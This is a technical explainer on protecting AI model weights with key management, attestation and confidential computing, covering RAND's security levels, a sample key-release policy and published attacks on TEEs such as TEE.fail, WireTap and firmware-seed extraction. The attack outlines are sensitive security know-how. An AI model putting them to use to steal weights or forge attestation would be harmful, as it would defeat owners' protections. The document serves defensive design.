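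Logging can alert the owner that a theft may have happened, but it doesn't stop the attack, because the KMS has returned the DEK by the time anyone reads the log. If the owner starts 50 nodes on Monday and the log lists 51 unwraps, somebody should look for the extra caller. The log is useful only if the administrators it monitors can't edit it, so RAND's fourth level calls for protection in hardware, for instance a one-way link that carries the records to a separate network. Even a complete log won't include decryptions by someone who already has the DEK.

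For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a node needs to load the weights. If the owner loads models during one hour a week, the KMS is unreachable for the other 167 hours. A replica (a running copy of the model) that crashes while the KMS is offline can't reload the weights until somebody reconnects it. The owner also has to make sure that an attacker with a stolen administrator account can't bring the KMS back online, which is easier when the KMS runs on the owner's own machine than when it is a cloud service.

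These measures work less well against a dishonest employee of the company that runs the KMS, or an intruder on a node that has permission to load the model:

| Countermeasure | Employee of the KMS operator | Intruder on a serving node |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | No effect if they can bypass the approval program | No effect, since no policy edit is necessary |
| Separate accounts | Little effect if the same company hosts both | No effect, since the node can reach both |
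| Externally held key | Prevents unwrapping without the customer's consent, though the DEK may still pass through the provider's KMS | No effect |
| Logging | Helps if the employee can't alter the log | The request looks like a normal load |
| Offline KMS | Helps if only the owner can connect it | Blocks new requests but not access to weights already on the node |

### RAND's requirements for keys

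RAND's second security level requires all keys to be in a KMS. At the third level, the devices that store the keys must not be shared with other organisations, which seems to exclude an ordinary cloud KMS on shared hardware.

At the fourth level, the TEE must generate the key that encrypts the weights, and the key must not exist anywhere else. The TEE may run only signed, audited code, which may output the model's answers but not the weights or the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this effectively requires a KMS inside the TEE. RAND asks for such a TEE only "when available", because confidential computing on GPUs was not ready for production in mid-2024.

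At the fifth level, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, RAND adds an irrecoverable key policy. The owner must not have any system for recovering a lost key, so losing a key means losing the data it protects. This is presumably because a recovery procedure is one more way to cause a decryption, and a thief could use it by posing as an employee who has lost a key. Losing a key could be very expensive, given that RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. An owner could reduce the risk by keeping several encrypted copies, each with its own irrecoverable key.

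For models in public use, RAND proposes a device like an HSM that stores the weights themselves. An ordinary HSM protects the KEK, but the DEK and the weights end up on another machine. The proposed device would answer prompts and allow limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would prevent it from outputting the weights. RAND knew of no existing implementation. RAND specifies a tamperproof enclosure at "Security Level 6" of the American standard FIPS 140-3, which appears to be a mistake because that standard has only four levels.

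From the fourth security level up, RAND calls for hardware that limits how much data can leave the protected environment, in addition to key controls. If the limit were 5% of the weights' size per year, for example, copying the whole model would take 20 years, even for someone who could decrypt it. RAND's experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the third level was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

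A preliminary draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026, develops RAND's fifth security level. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers and wants this level of security to be possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers only measures that need years of preparation. It would require two people to authorise operations on the most sensitive models or their keys. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must have the highest of five internal clearances.

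Thiergart and colleagues also want the accelerator to do the decryption itself and to have its own key store that the host computer can't access. RAND's fourth level requires a TEE but doesn't specify which chip it should be on. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs don't meet the draft's requirements because they still depend on a TEE on the CPU. The draft lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

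NIST is also revising the general American guidance on keys, *Recommendation for Key Management*, and took comments on a draft (Barker and Barker, 2025) until February 2026. AI developers don't publish which of RAND's security levels they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing the second level and moving to the third. If so, most of them probably still depend on a KMS whose policy an administrator can edit.

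### Disabling a key at noon

Suppose a thief steals the ciphertext and the wrapped DEK. The owner learns of the theft and disables the KEK at noon, while fifty replicas are running.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11:59 | Another node receives the DEK and starts its download | It finishes loading after noon and begins to serve |
| 12:00 | The owner disables the KEK | The KMS stops unwrapping DEKs |
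| 12:01 | Users send prompts to the 50 replicas | All 50 answer as before |
| 12:10 | The operator starts a new node | It can download the ciphertext but can't get the DEK, so the load fails |
| 12:20 | A replica crashes and restarts | The load fails, unless the node has kept the DEK or a plaintext copy |
| 12:30 | The thief asks the KMS to unwrap the stolen DEK | The KMS refuses, even if the thief has a valid credential |
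| 12:40 | A second thief, who had the DEK unwrapped at 11:00, decrypts a stolen copy | The decryption succeeds |

Cloud services can take a few minutes to apply such a change everywhere, so a request just after noon might still get through.

The running replicas keep serving because they need the KMS only while loading, and their weights are already in GPU memory as plaintext. If 2% of the replicas restart each day, half will still be serving after 34 days.

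To stop them sooner, the owner has to shut them down, which requires control of the servers. A customer running the model on its own machines could keep it in service indefinitely by never restarting it. The owner could have the software in the TEE contact the KMS every hour and erase the weights unless the KMS approves continued use. This would limit the delay to about an hour, but a long KMS outage would then take down the whole service. Copies of the weights elsewhere on the node could also survive a shutdown.

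Disabling a key is reversible, so a thief with an administrator's account could enable it again. Deletion is permanent, but cloud services commonly delay it by days or weeks in case it was a mistake. If only one credential has leaked, the owner can remove that caller from the key's policy, and the other nodes can still load the model.

Rotating the KEK at noon, instead of disabling it, wouldn't revoke anyone's access. The KMS would typically keep the old version for existing DEKs, so the loads at 12:10 and 12:20 would succeed, and so would the thief's request at 12:30 if their credential were valid. Rotation limits how many DEKs depend on one version of the KEK, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key for a similar reason.

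To shut out the 12:30 thief without interrupting new loads, the owner can wrap the DEK again under a separate KEK, give the nodes the new wrapped DEK, and then disable the old KEK. This is quick because the encrypted checkpoint does not change. It has no effect on the 12:40 thief, who already has the DEK.

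## Releasing a key only to an attested machine

A credential identifies the account calling the KMS but not the software on the caller's machine. Any of the eight engineers who install software on the serving nodes could add a program that copies the DEK, and the KMS would still answer the nodes' requests. Attestation lets the owner require a node to send signed evidence of its hardware and software. The node receives the DEK only if that evidence satisfies the owner's policy.

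### Roles and terms in RFC 9334

The usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define the roles and the information that passes between them, but not the message formats. One of their examples is a manufacturer whose devices contain an encrypted machine learning model. A device gets the key only after it passes attestation, and the attacker may be the customer who bought the device.

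- A measurement is a hash of the software and configuration that a machine started with.
- Evidence is a set of statements about a machine, such as its measurements, firmware versions and debug setting, normally signed with a key inside the hardware. RFC 9334 calls the machine the attester.
- A reference value is a value that the policy accepts as approved. It can be one exact measurement or the lower end of a range, such as the oldest acceptable firmware version.
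- The verifier is the service that compares the evidence with the reference values and issues an attestation result.
- The key broker is the service that releases the key if the result satisfies the owner's policy. RFC 9334 has only a general term, "relying party", for any service that acts on an attestation result.
- An endorsement is a manufacturer's assurance, usually a certificate, that a signing key belongs to one of its genuine chips.

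One organisation can take several of these roles. In NVIDIA's trust model, the model owner decides the release conditions, while a key-release authority manages the reference values, the verifier's policy and the KMS. The verifier and the key broker make separate decisions. For example, the verifier might establish that a node is a genuine AMD server running image X, and the broker might then release the key for model A to that node, but not the key for model B, because of the image it runs.

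Machines often build up a measurement in stages. The firmware hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) before starting it, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, and so on. A platform configuration register, or PCR, combines these hashes. If *H* is the hash function, *c*ᵢ is the component about to start and ‖ means joining two strings, each step updates the register's value *M* like this:

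*M*ᵢ = *H*(*M*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*c*ᵢ))

The register returns to a fixed value when the machine restarts, and until then software can change it only through this formula. A tampered kernel can therefore add more hashes but can't remove its own, because it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash. AMD and Intel processors also calculate a launch measurement from a CVM's initial memory before the CVM runs its first instruction.

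A measurement covers only what the machine hashes. If the approved image downloads a configuration file after starting, someone could change that file without changing the measurement. The image therefore has to verify the file, for example by checking a signature. It verifies the encrypted checkpoint using the AES-GCM tags and the owner's signature.

### Attestation, authentication and secure boot

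Authentication identifies the caller, usually by a credential, and a thief who copies the credential can use it from any computer. Attestation verifies the caller's hardware and software, but not who owns the machine. A genuine server running the approved image would produce valid evidence even in a thief's office, where the thief could also attack the chips physically.

Birkholz and colleagues therefore warn against authorising a machine just because its hardware is genuine and healthy. They give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A key broker likewise needs to check both that a machine is genuine and healthy and that it is one of the machines allowed to receive the key.

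With secure boot, a machine verifies each component's signature before starting it and refuses to run software without an approved signature. The machine does this check locally, so a remote model owner can't tell whether secure boot was on. A machine that relies on attestation alone will run any software, but it sends a record of that software to a verifier, and the key broker can refuse to release the key.

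Secure boot accepts a two-year-old kernel with a known flaw if the kernel has a valid signature and isn't on the machine's list of banned software. With attestation, the node doesn't get the DEK, because the old kernel's hash doesn't match the reference value. An owner can use both, and can require evidence that secure boot was on.

### One release, message by message

Suppose a new node, a CVM on an AMD server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, needs version 3 of model A. The exchange below follows the outline in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and adds a temporary key to protect the reply, as AWS KMS does.

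1. Request. The node sends the key broker its credential, the name of the model and the wrapped DEK.
2. Nonce. The verifier generates a random 32-byte number for this request alone, called a nonce, and the node receives it.
3. Temporary key. Software inside the TEE generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key stays in the TEE's memory.
4. CPU evidence. The software asks the processor for a signed report. The report has 64 bytes that the software can fill as it likes, and it fills them with the hash SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key), which is exactly 64 bytes long. The processor adds the launch measurement, its firmware versions and the debug setting, and signs the whole report.
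5. GPU evidence. The software passes the same nonce to each GPU and gets back eight signed reports on the GPUs' firmware and mode.
6. Submission. The node sends the nine reports, their certificates and the temporary public key.
7. Verification. The verifier recalculates the hash from step 4 and checks the signatures. It follows the certificates back to AMD and NVIDIA, makes sure that neither company has revoked one, and compares the firmware and measurements with the reference values.
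8. Decision. The broker checks the verifier's result and the node's credential against the release policy. If both are acceptable, the KMS unwraps the DEK with the KEK.
9. Reply. The broker encrypts the 32-byte DEK to the temporary public key and sends it to the node.
10. Unwrapping. The software in the TEE recovers the DEK with the private key, erases the private key and starts to decrypt the checkpoint.

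### Replay, interception and substituted images

These precautions are necessary because every message passes through a host that the infrastructure operator controls. A dishonest operator could try a replay, submitting evidence that the machine produced earlier. For example, the operator could record a node's evidence on Monday, install old firmware with a known flaw on Tuesday, and send Monday's evidence with Tuesday's request. The verifier would reject the evidence because it doesn't contain Tuesday's nonce.

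The temporary key also makes replay less useful, since the broker would encrypt the DEK to Monday's public key. But if the operator has since extracted Monday's private key from the TEE, only the nonce prevents them from stealing the DEK.

A verifier could use timestamps instead of a nonce, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no trusted clock. A nonce proves only that the hardware signed the evidence after the verifier chose the nonce. The values in the evidence can be much older than the signature. For example, a node that has been running for 90 days can send a report that was signed today but contains a launch measurement from 90 days ago.

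The second attack is interception. The host forwards genuine evidence from the CVM and tries to keep the DEK that comes back. Because the reply is encrypted to the temporary public key, the host gets only ciphertext. It could substitute its own public key in step 6, but that key's hash wouldn't match the 64 bytes that the processor signed. The substitution would work if the signed report didn't cover the public key. NVIDIA's flow specifies a secure channel into the CVM, which gives the same protection if the signed evidence covers the channel's key.

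Since the operator launches the CVM, it could also add a remote login to the approved image and start the modified version instead. This CVM would run on genuine hardware, answer with a fresh nonce and have its own temporary key, so it would pass every check except the launch measurement, which would differ from the reference value.

The certificates stop a simpler fraud, in which a program imitates a processor and signs reports with an invented key. The revocation lists cover certificates that the manufacturer has withdrawn, for instance after someone has extracted a signing key from a chip. Firmware versions need a separate check because a genuine processor with old firmware still signs valid reports. But old firmware can't produce a valid report that shows a newer version, because AMD derives the signing key partly from the firmware version and old firmware can't derive the key for a newer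 one.

### Joining the CPU's and the GPUs' evidence

The weights pass through the CVM's memory into GPU memory, so the owner needs evidence about both the CVM and the GPUs. If the verifier checks only the CPU, the operator can leave the GPUs in their ordinary mode, which doesn't stop the host from reading the 84 GB of weights on each of them. If it checks only the GPUs, the operator can run the inference software in an ordinary virtual machine, and the hypervisor can copy all 671 GB as the weights pass through that machine's memory.

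If the accelerator obtained the key itself, as in one of the designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, evidence from the accelerator alone would be enough to release the key. NVIDIA's current GPUs need a TEE on the CPU, so a node that uses them has to attest both the TEE and the GPU.

RFC 9334 calls a machine like this a composite device. Each part produces its own evidence, and one part, the lead attester, collects it all and sends it to the verifier. The RFC gives the example of a large router in which only the main slot can communicate with the verifier. On the serving node, the CVM is the lead attester, and the eight GPUs communicate with the verifier through it.

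NVIDIA binds the evidence from the CPU, the GPU and the guest (the software inside the CVM) to a single nonce. This prevents the operator from combining today's CPU report with last week's GPU reports, but it doesn't prove that the GPUs that signed the reports are attached to the CVM. An operator with eight GPUs in confidential mode and eight in ordinary mode could send the nonce to the first eight and attach the other eight to the CVM.

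The software inside the CVM has to rule this out. The guest's GPU driver sets up an encrypted session with each attached GPU, and the attestation software needs to confirm that the GPU in the session is the one that signed the report. The verifier can't observe this check, but it can use the CPU's launch measurement to confirm that the CVM started with software that performs it. A stricter design could also put a hash of the GPU reports in the CPU report's 64 bytes, together with the nonce and the public key, so the CPU's signature would cover all nine reports.

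The policy should also state how many reports a node must provide. If a node with eight GPUs could pass with seven good reports, 84 GB of weights would go to an unchecked GPU.

Separate services can verify the two kinds of evidence. In NVIDIA's design for the open-source Confidential Containers project, the verifier can pass specialised evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or to Intel Trust Authority. The owner then depends on those companies' verification results and on a connection to their services.

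A verifier that checks GPU evidence itself still needs NVIDIA's reference data for the GPU firmware. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* tells operators of isolated networks to store this data in advance. They also have to keep it current, because a GPU with newer firmware could otherwise fail the check.

### Who verifies, and who holds the key

Several products implement versions of this exchange. In the table, an enclave is a small isolated environment that runs alongside an ordinary virtual machine, and a container is a program packaged with the files it needs.

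| Implementation | What the evidence covers | Who verifies | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS with Nitro Enclaves | The enclave's image; optionally its signing certificate and parent machine | AWS KMS | AWS KMS |
| AWS KMS with NitroTPM | The software that a whole virtual machine booted | AWS KMS | AWS KMS |
| Azure Secure Key Release | The hardware and configuration of a CVM or enclave | Microsoft's attestation service | Azure Key Vault or Managed HSM |
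| Google Confidential Space | Google's operating system image, the container and the debug setting | Google's attestation service | Usually Google's Cloud KMS |
| Trustee, in Confidential Containers | The CPU's TEE, the guest software and the GPUs | Trustee's attestation service, which can pass evidence to NVIDIA or Intel | Trustee's key broker, or a KMS behind it |
| NVIDIA's design with Fortanix | The CPU's TEE, the guest image and the GPUs | Fortanix Confidential Computing Manager | Fortanix Data Security Manager |

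AWS has the simplest arrangement because its KMS is the verifier, key broker and key store. The sample policy in AWS's *Amazon KMS condition keys for Amazon Nitro Enclaves* names one account role and one 384-bit image hash. Requests under that policy fail without a valid attestation document from an enclave. An enclave can unwrap a DEK, but it can't serve a large model because it can't use a GPU. NitroTPM attests a whole virtual machine, which can have GPUs. AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* describes a condition on the machine's PCR values for the same kinds of request. This condition covers the machine's boot software and doesn't involve separate signed reports from the GPUs.

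An AWS customer can choose how narrow to make the condition for releasing a key. According to *AWS Nitro Cryptographic Attestation*, documentation from the confidential computing company Anjuna, PCR0 identifies the exact enclave image, PCR8 identifies the certificate that signed the image, and PCR4 identifies the virtual machine that launched the enclave. With PCR0, the owner has to edit the policy for every software update. PCR8 avoids these edits, but a policy that relies on it accepts every image the owner has signed with that certificate, including older versions with known flaws. PCR4 ties the key to one virtual machine, so a service with 50 of them would need 50 approved values.

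The condition also has to be in every statement that grants access. If the owner writes one statement for the enclaves that requires a hash and another for a backup program that doesn't, anyone who takes over the backup program's account can unwrap the DEK on an ordinary computer. Prowler, a tool that scans cloud accounts for mistakes like this, rates a missing attestation condition as high severity. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS Policy to Authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* warns that if the account's general access rules, which are separate from the key policy, can also grant use of the key, any administrator of those rules can bypass the condition.

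Azure and Google separate the verifier from the key store. The node sends its evidence to the cloud's attestation service, receives a signed token, and presents the token to the key store to obtain the key. RFC 9334 calls this the passport model, because a traveller gets a passport from one authority and shows it to another. In the alternative, the background-check model, the node sends its evidence to the key broker, which passes it to the verifier to check.

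A passport is convenient if several services need to see it, but it can become outdated. If a token lasts an hour and the owner withdraws approval of an image five minutes after a node gets the token, the node could still collect the key during the remaining 55 minutes, unless the key broker makes its own check.

Azure's Secure Key Release sends the node the stored key itself, encrypted to a public key from the token, while AWS's KMS keeps the KEK and returns only an unwrapped DEK. If an Azure customer stored a KEK for release, the node would receive it and could unwrap every DEK under it. If one KEK covered 200 checkpoints, a flaw in one node could expose all of them. The customer can avoid this by storing a separate key for each checkpoint.

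In Google's Confidential Space, the program uses the token to obtain a temporary credential, then uses that credential to ask Cloud KMS to decrypt. It receives the result over an ordinary encrypted connection that ends inside the CVM. The software in the CVM must keep the token and the credential secret, because an attacker who copied them might be able to use them elsewhere until they expired.

Each of the three companies usually runs the machine and the verifier and also holds the key. This arrangement protects the weights from other customers, from thieves with a stolen credential and from many of the provider's own staff. But an owner who doesn't trust the provider at all gains little from evidence that the provider itself checks. RFC 9334 keeps the roles separate, and the owner can too, by having another company run the verifier and the key broker or by running them itself.

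Trustee, the Confidential Containers project's open-source set of services for attestation and key release, can run on the owner's own machines. In the sequence NVIDIA describes, an agent in the CVM sends evidence to the key broker, which forwards it to the attestation service. If the evidence passes, the broker gives the agent a token, which the agent uses to request the model key. The broker fetches the key from its store and delivers it to another program in the CVM, which makes it available to the container. The exchange follows the background-check pattern until the token is issued and the passport pattern after that. An owner that runs Trustee must supply the reference values and, as with its own KMS, keep the service available.

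NVIDIA's 2026 design with the security company Fortanix is for a customer who runs another company's model on its own servers. Fortanix's Confidential Computing Manager checks the CPU and GPU evidence and issues a certificate to the CVM, and its Data Security Manager releases the model key under the approved policy. NVIDIA validated the design on Dell servers with AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Each server has about 760 GiB (816 GB) of GPU memory, enough for the 671 GB example with 145 GB to spare.

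The customer can use the two services over the internet or manage its own installation of them. In either case, NVIDIA gives the model owner control over the model-key policy and the customer control over infrastructure and availability. If the key manager is on the customer's premises, the model owner has to make sure the customer's administrators can maintain it but can't edit that policy.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

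The confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for this last situation in September 2026. With OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, the model owner signs conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets them. In Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE described the aim as protecting "the model from the customer".

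The protocol resembles the exchange above. The protected program requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, and the CPU evidence binds this challenge to a measurement of the program and to a temporary key. GPU evidence does the same where the owner requires it. The broker checks certificates, signatures, revocation and freshness before encrypting the DEK for that program. The owner can withdraw access later, but this alone doesn't stop a node that already has the DEK, just as disabling a KEK doesn't.

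The first release is a developer preview with a specification, a Python software kit and 91 conformance checks in four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10 checks, from first to fourth). The checks test whether an implementation follows the protocol's logic, using artificial certificates in place of AMD's, Intel's or NVIDIA's. They don't cover cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. A key broker that accepted GPU reports with forged signatures could therefore pass all 91 checks and still send the DEK to a node with unprotected GPUs.

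The public demonstration is even further from a real deployment, since the key broker and the protected program run in the same ordinary Python process, with artificial evidence and a placeholder key. OPAQUE says that it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. That would be better evidence, but the company is reporting on its own test. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the software kit were identical across 5,948 files. Customers can therefore rebuild the kit to check that they have the published version, but a match doesn't show whether that version is secure.

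Help Net Security advises separately testing the hardware of the machine that the owner plans to use. Even that test wouldn't detect a report signed with a key that an attacker had extracted from a genuine chip, because the report's signature would be valid.

### A sample policy and three machines

Here is a policy for the running example, with invented version numbers. The key broker may release the DEK of model A, version 3, only if all of these conditions are true:

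1. The request comes with the credential of the owner's serving account.
2. All the reports contain the nonce for this request, and the verifier issued it less than 60 seconds ago.
3. There are one CPU report and eight GPU reports, with valid signatures and unrevoked certificates from AMD and NVIDIA.
4. The CPU firmware is version 24 or later, and the GPU firmware is on the approved list.
5. The launch measurement matches serving image 7.1 or 7.2.
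6. Debugging is off in the CVM, and confidential mode is on in all eight GPUs.

If a report is missing or the verifier doesn't respond, the broker refuses to release the DEK. Otherwise it encrypts the DEK with the temporary public key, sends it and logs the release.

Three machines send requests. All of them have the right credential, genuine chips and serving image 7.2.

| Condition | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
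|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Credential | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Nonce | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Signatures and certificates | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Firmware | Pass (24) | Fail (22) | Pass (24) |
| 5. Launch measurement | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 6. Debugging and GPU mode | Pass | Pass | Fail (debugging on) |
| Decision | Release the DEK | Refuse | Refuse |

Machine 2 has an accurate report and an approved image, and no manufacturer has revoked its certificates. The broker withholds the key only because the machine's firmware is older than the policy's minimum version. Its operator can install version 24, restart the machine and try again.

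The owner has to coordinate the minimum version with the operator. If the owner raises the minimum to 24 while 30 of the 50 serving nodes still have version 22, those 30 keep serving but fail to load the model when they next restart, as they would if the owner had disabled the KEK.

Machine 3 is more dangerous because it is in debug mode, which lets the host have the processor decrypt the CVM's memory. If the broker sent it the DEK, the operator could read the DEK and then the weights. The launch measurement is still correct, since the machine started the approved image and AMD records the debug setting in a separate field of the report. If the policy checked only the measurement, the broker would release the key to this machine.

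An AWS enclave in debug mode reports zeros in place of its PCR values, so it fails any policy that requires a particular image hash. Google's token has a separate entry for the debug setting, so the owner has to write a policy condition that checks it.

Condition 5 accepts two images so that the owner can update the nodes gradually. The owner adds the measurement of 7.2 to the policy, restarts the nodes one at a time with the new image, and then removes 7.1. If the owner forgets to remove it and someone later finds a flaw in 7.1, a dishonest operator can start the old image and the broker will send it the DEK, even if all 50 regular nodes are running 7.2.

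## Does a passed attestation justify releasing the key?

Machine 1 met all six conditions of the sample policy, so the key broker sent it the DEK. What the owner really wants to know is whether the people who run machine 1 can now read the weights. The argument that they can't has four premises:

1. The key that signed the evidence is still inside genuine hardware.
2. The evidence describes the machine that will receive the DEK.
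3. The approved software keeps the weights inside the TEE.
4. The TEE's isolation holds for as long as the weights are there.

The verifier's checks are evidence for these premises but don't prove them. If a premise is false, the broker can follow its policy correctly and still give the weights to the wrong people.

### Premise 1: the signing key is still inside genuine hardware

The verifier can't detect a false report signed with a key from a genuine processor. Three attacks published in September and October 2025 need less than $1,000 of equipment, although supporters of trusted execution environments (TEEs) often said that extracting such a key would take an expensive laboratory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment.

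All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, to exploit the way servers encrypt their memory. Unlike AES-GCM, this encryption has no IV that changes with each message, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone who can see the memory traffic can learn from the repetitions. Intel's older SGX, a technology for enclaves on PCs, didn't have this weakness, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, less than a thousandth of the example checkpoint. Chip makers gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte of memory.

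| Attack | Processors | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The machine's SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, which on Intel can expose attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5, all with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel's key for certifying attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD CVM |

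WireTap's researchers extracted an SGX machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. They told The Hacker News (2025) that the machine was "in fully trusted status", so checking its firmware version wouldn't have helped. The Intel machine that Chuang and colleagues attacked in TEE.fail was also fully up to date. With its attestation key, they could sign SGX or TDX reports on any computer, even one without a TEE.

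The result for AMD was narrower, as Chuang and colleagues describe extracting only signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside the CVM. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, also lists AMD attestation keys among the things TEE.fail extracted. The OpenSSL result still shows that someone with access to the memory bus can steal secrets from an AMD CVM, and a serving node's secrets include the DEK.

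TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). An outside thief would struggle to get both kernel control and physical access, but the infrastructure operator already has both. KU Leuven, one of the universities behind Battering RAM, mentions data centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for that attack, and says it leaves no trace.

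The manufacturers reply they never promised protection against this. Intel doesn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public vulnerability catalogue, though it says a stricter memory mode on its newer Xeons helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position for DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

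That reply doesn't cover a May 2026 attack that needs no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full administrator control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which an operator has.

Anyone with the seed can get around the way AMD ties signing keys to firmware versions. For version *v* of a firmware layer, the processor hashes the layer's starting secret 255 − *v* times, which is 231 times for version 24 and 233 times for version 22. Version 22 firmware would have to reverse two hashes to sign as version 24, which is infeasible. Someone with the root seed can calculate the value for any version. A dishonest operator could therefore install old firmware on a Milan server, extract the seed, and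 forge reports that satisfy the owner's minimum of 24.

AMD told Shen and Qin that no action was necessary because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits an older, known vulnerability to run unsigned firmware. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that this method does not work on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. But the operator chooses which firmware to install, and AMD designed the versioned keys to expose operators who return to an older version. An owner who takes the attack seriously should refuse Milan processors, because raising the minimum firmware version does not stop a forged report.

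For other processors, the best available defense is to control where the machines are. Every processor has a unique chip ID, and the manufacturer's certificates tie its signing key to that ID. The owner could add a seventh condition to the policy, that the processor be on a list of those in its 50 serving nodes. A key taken from a thief's own processor can sign only for that processor, which wouldn't be on the list, so the thief would have to attack one of the listed machines.

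Someone has to vouch for the list. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each chip ID, and the verifier compares the certified ID with the one in the evidence. This takes about 5 milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD lets registered cloud providers sign reports with a key that identifies the provider. The Proof of Cloud Alliance uses physical inspections and majority votes to maintain a shared register of processors and their locations. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate security chip on the host instead. Sakurai reports that this takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds. The delay hardly matters for a node that is about to download 671 GB, but the extra chip has its own vulnerabilities.

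A certificate from the organisation shows who claims to manage a processor, but it doesn't show who can open the server. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. This exclusion may be acceptable for a large cloud company with guarded buildings, but it doesn't suit designs like OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, where the customer runs the servers and would be vouching for itself.

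### Premise 2: the evidence describes the machine that will receive the key

In the release exchange for machine 1, the processor signed a hash of the nonce and the temporary public key, so the host couldn't substitute its own public key to obtain the DEK. Some systems tie the evidence to the recipient less closely. Sakurai describes a relay attack, listed in 2026 as CVE-2026-33697, on protocols that combine attestation with TLS, the usual encryption for internet connections. An attacker in the middle opens one connection to the real TEE and another to the verifier, then passes off the TEE's evidence as its own. The attack works even with a fresh nonce, because the real TEE signs the nonce during the attack. Including the recipient's public key in the signed evidence, as in machine 1's exchange, prevents it.

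In a diversion attack, the attacker steers the connection to a different TEE with the same software. For example, a dishonest operator starts a 51st CVM with serving image 7.2 on a server in a back room and sends the key request from there. The evidence is genuine and describes the machine that gets the DEK, but the owner didn't intend that machine to receive it. Sakurai argues that this is harmless unless someone can physically attack the unintended machine, because two sound TEEs with identical software protect the weights equally well. That seems right for secrecy, and a list of accepted chip IDs would exclude the extra server anyway.

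GPUs make it harder to justify releasing a key after a passed attestation, because the attestation can come from a different computer. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge Intel's reports, they presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers in TDX. One of their test applications, a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while the workload ran without any TEE protection.

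An attacker who can forge the CPU report doesn't need to extract a signing key from the GPU. Only software inside the CVM can confirm which GPUs are attached, and if the CPU report is forged, neither that software nor the CVM may exist. The GPU reports are still genuine, but they are no longer evidence of where the weights will go.

An owner can narrow this gap by listing which eight GPUs belong with each CPU and refusing other combinations. This would stop an attacker with a forged report from an unlisted CPU. The attack would still work for someone, such as a dishonest operator, who can extract the key from a listed CPU and get fresh reports from its GPUs.

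### Premise 3: the approved software keeps the weights inside

A launch measurement identifies the software a machine started. It doesn't show whether that software is safe, so the owner has to establish its safety before adding the measurement to the policy, and keep checking afterwards.

Old images that the policy still accepts, like image 7.1 in the sample policy, are the easiest weakness to exploit. An attacker can choose to run any accepted image, so protection is only as strong as the weakest one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. If the owner approves a new image every month and never removes any, a flaw fixed in the twentieth image may still be exploitable in the 19 before it.

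The remedy is to remove reference values promptly. For a routine update, the owner can wait until every node runs the new image. If someone finds a serious flaw in 7.1, it is probably better to remove its reference value at once, even though nodes still running 7.1 then can't reload the model after a crash. If a policy accepts every image signed with a particular certificate, there is no single value to remove, so the owner has to replace the certificate and sign the good images again.

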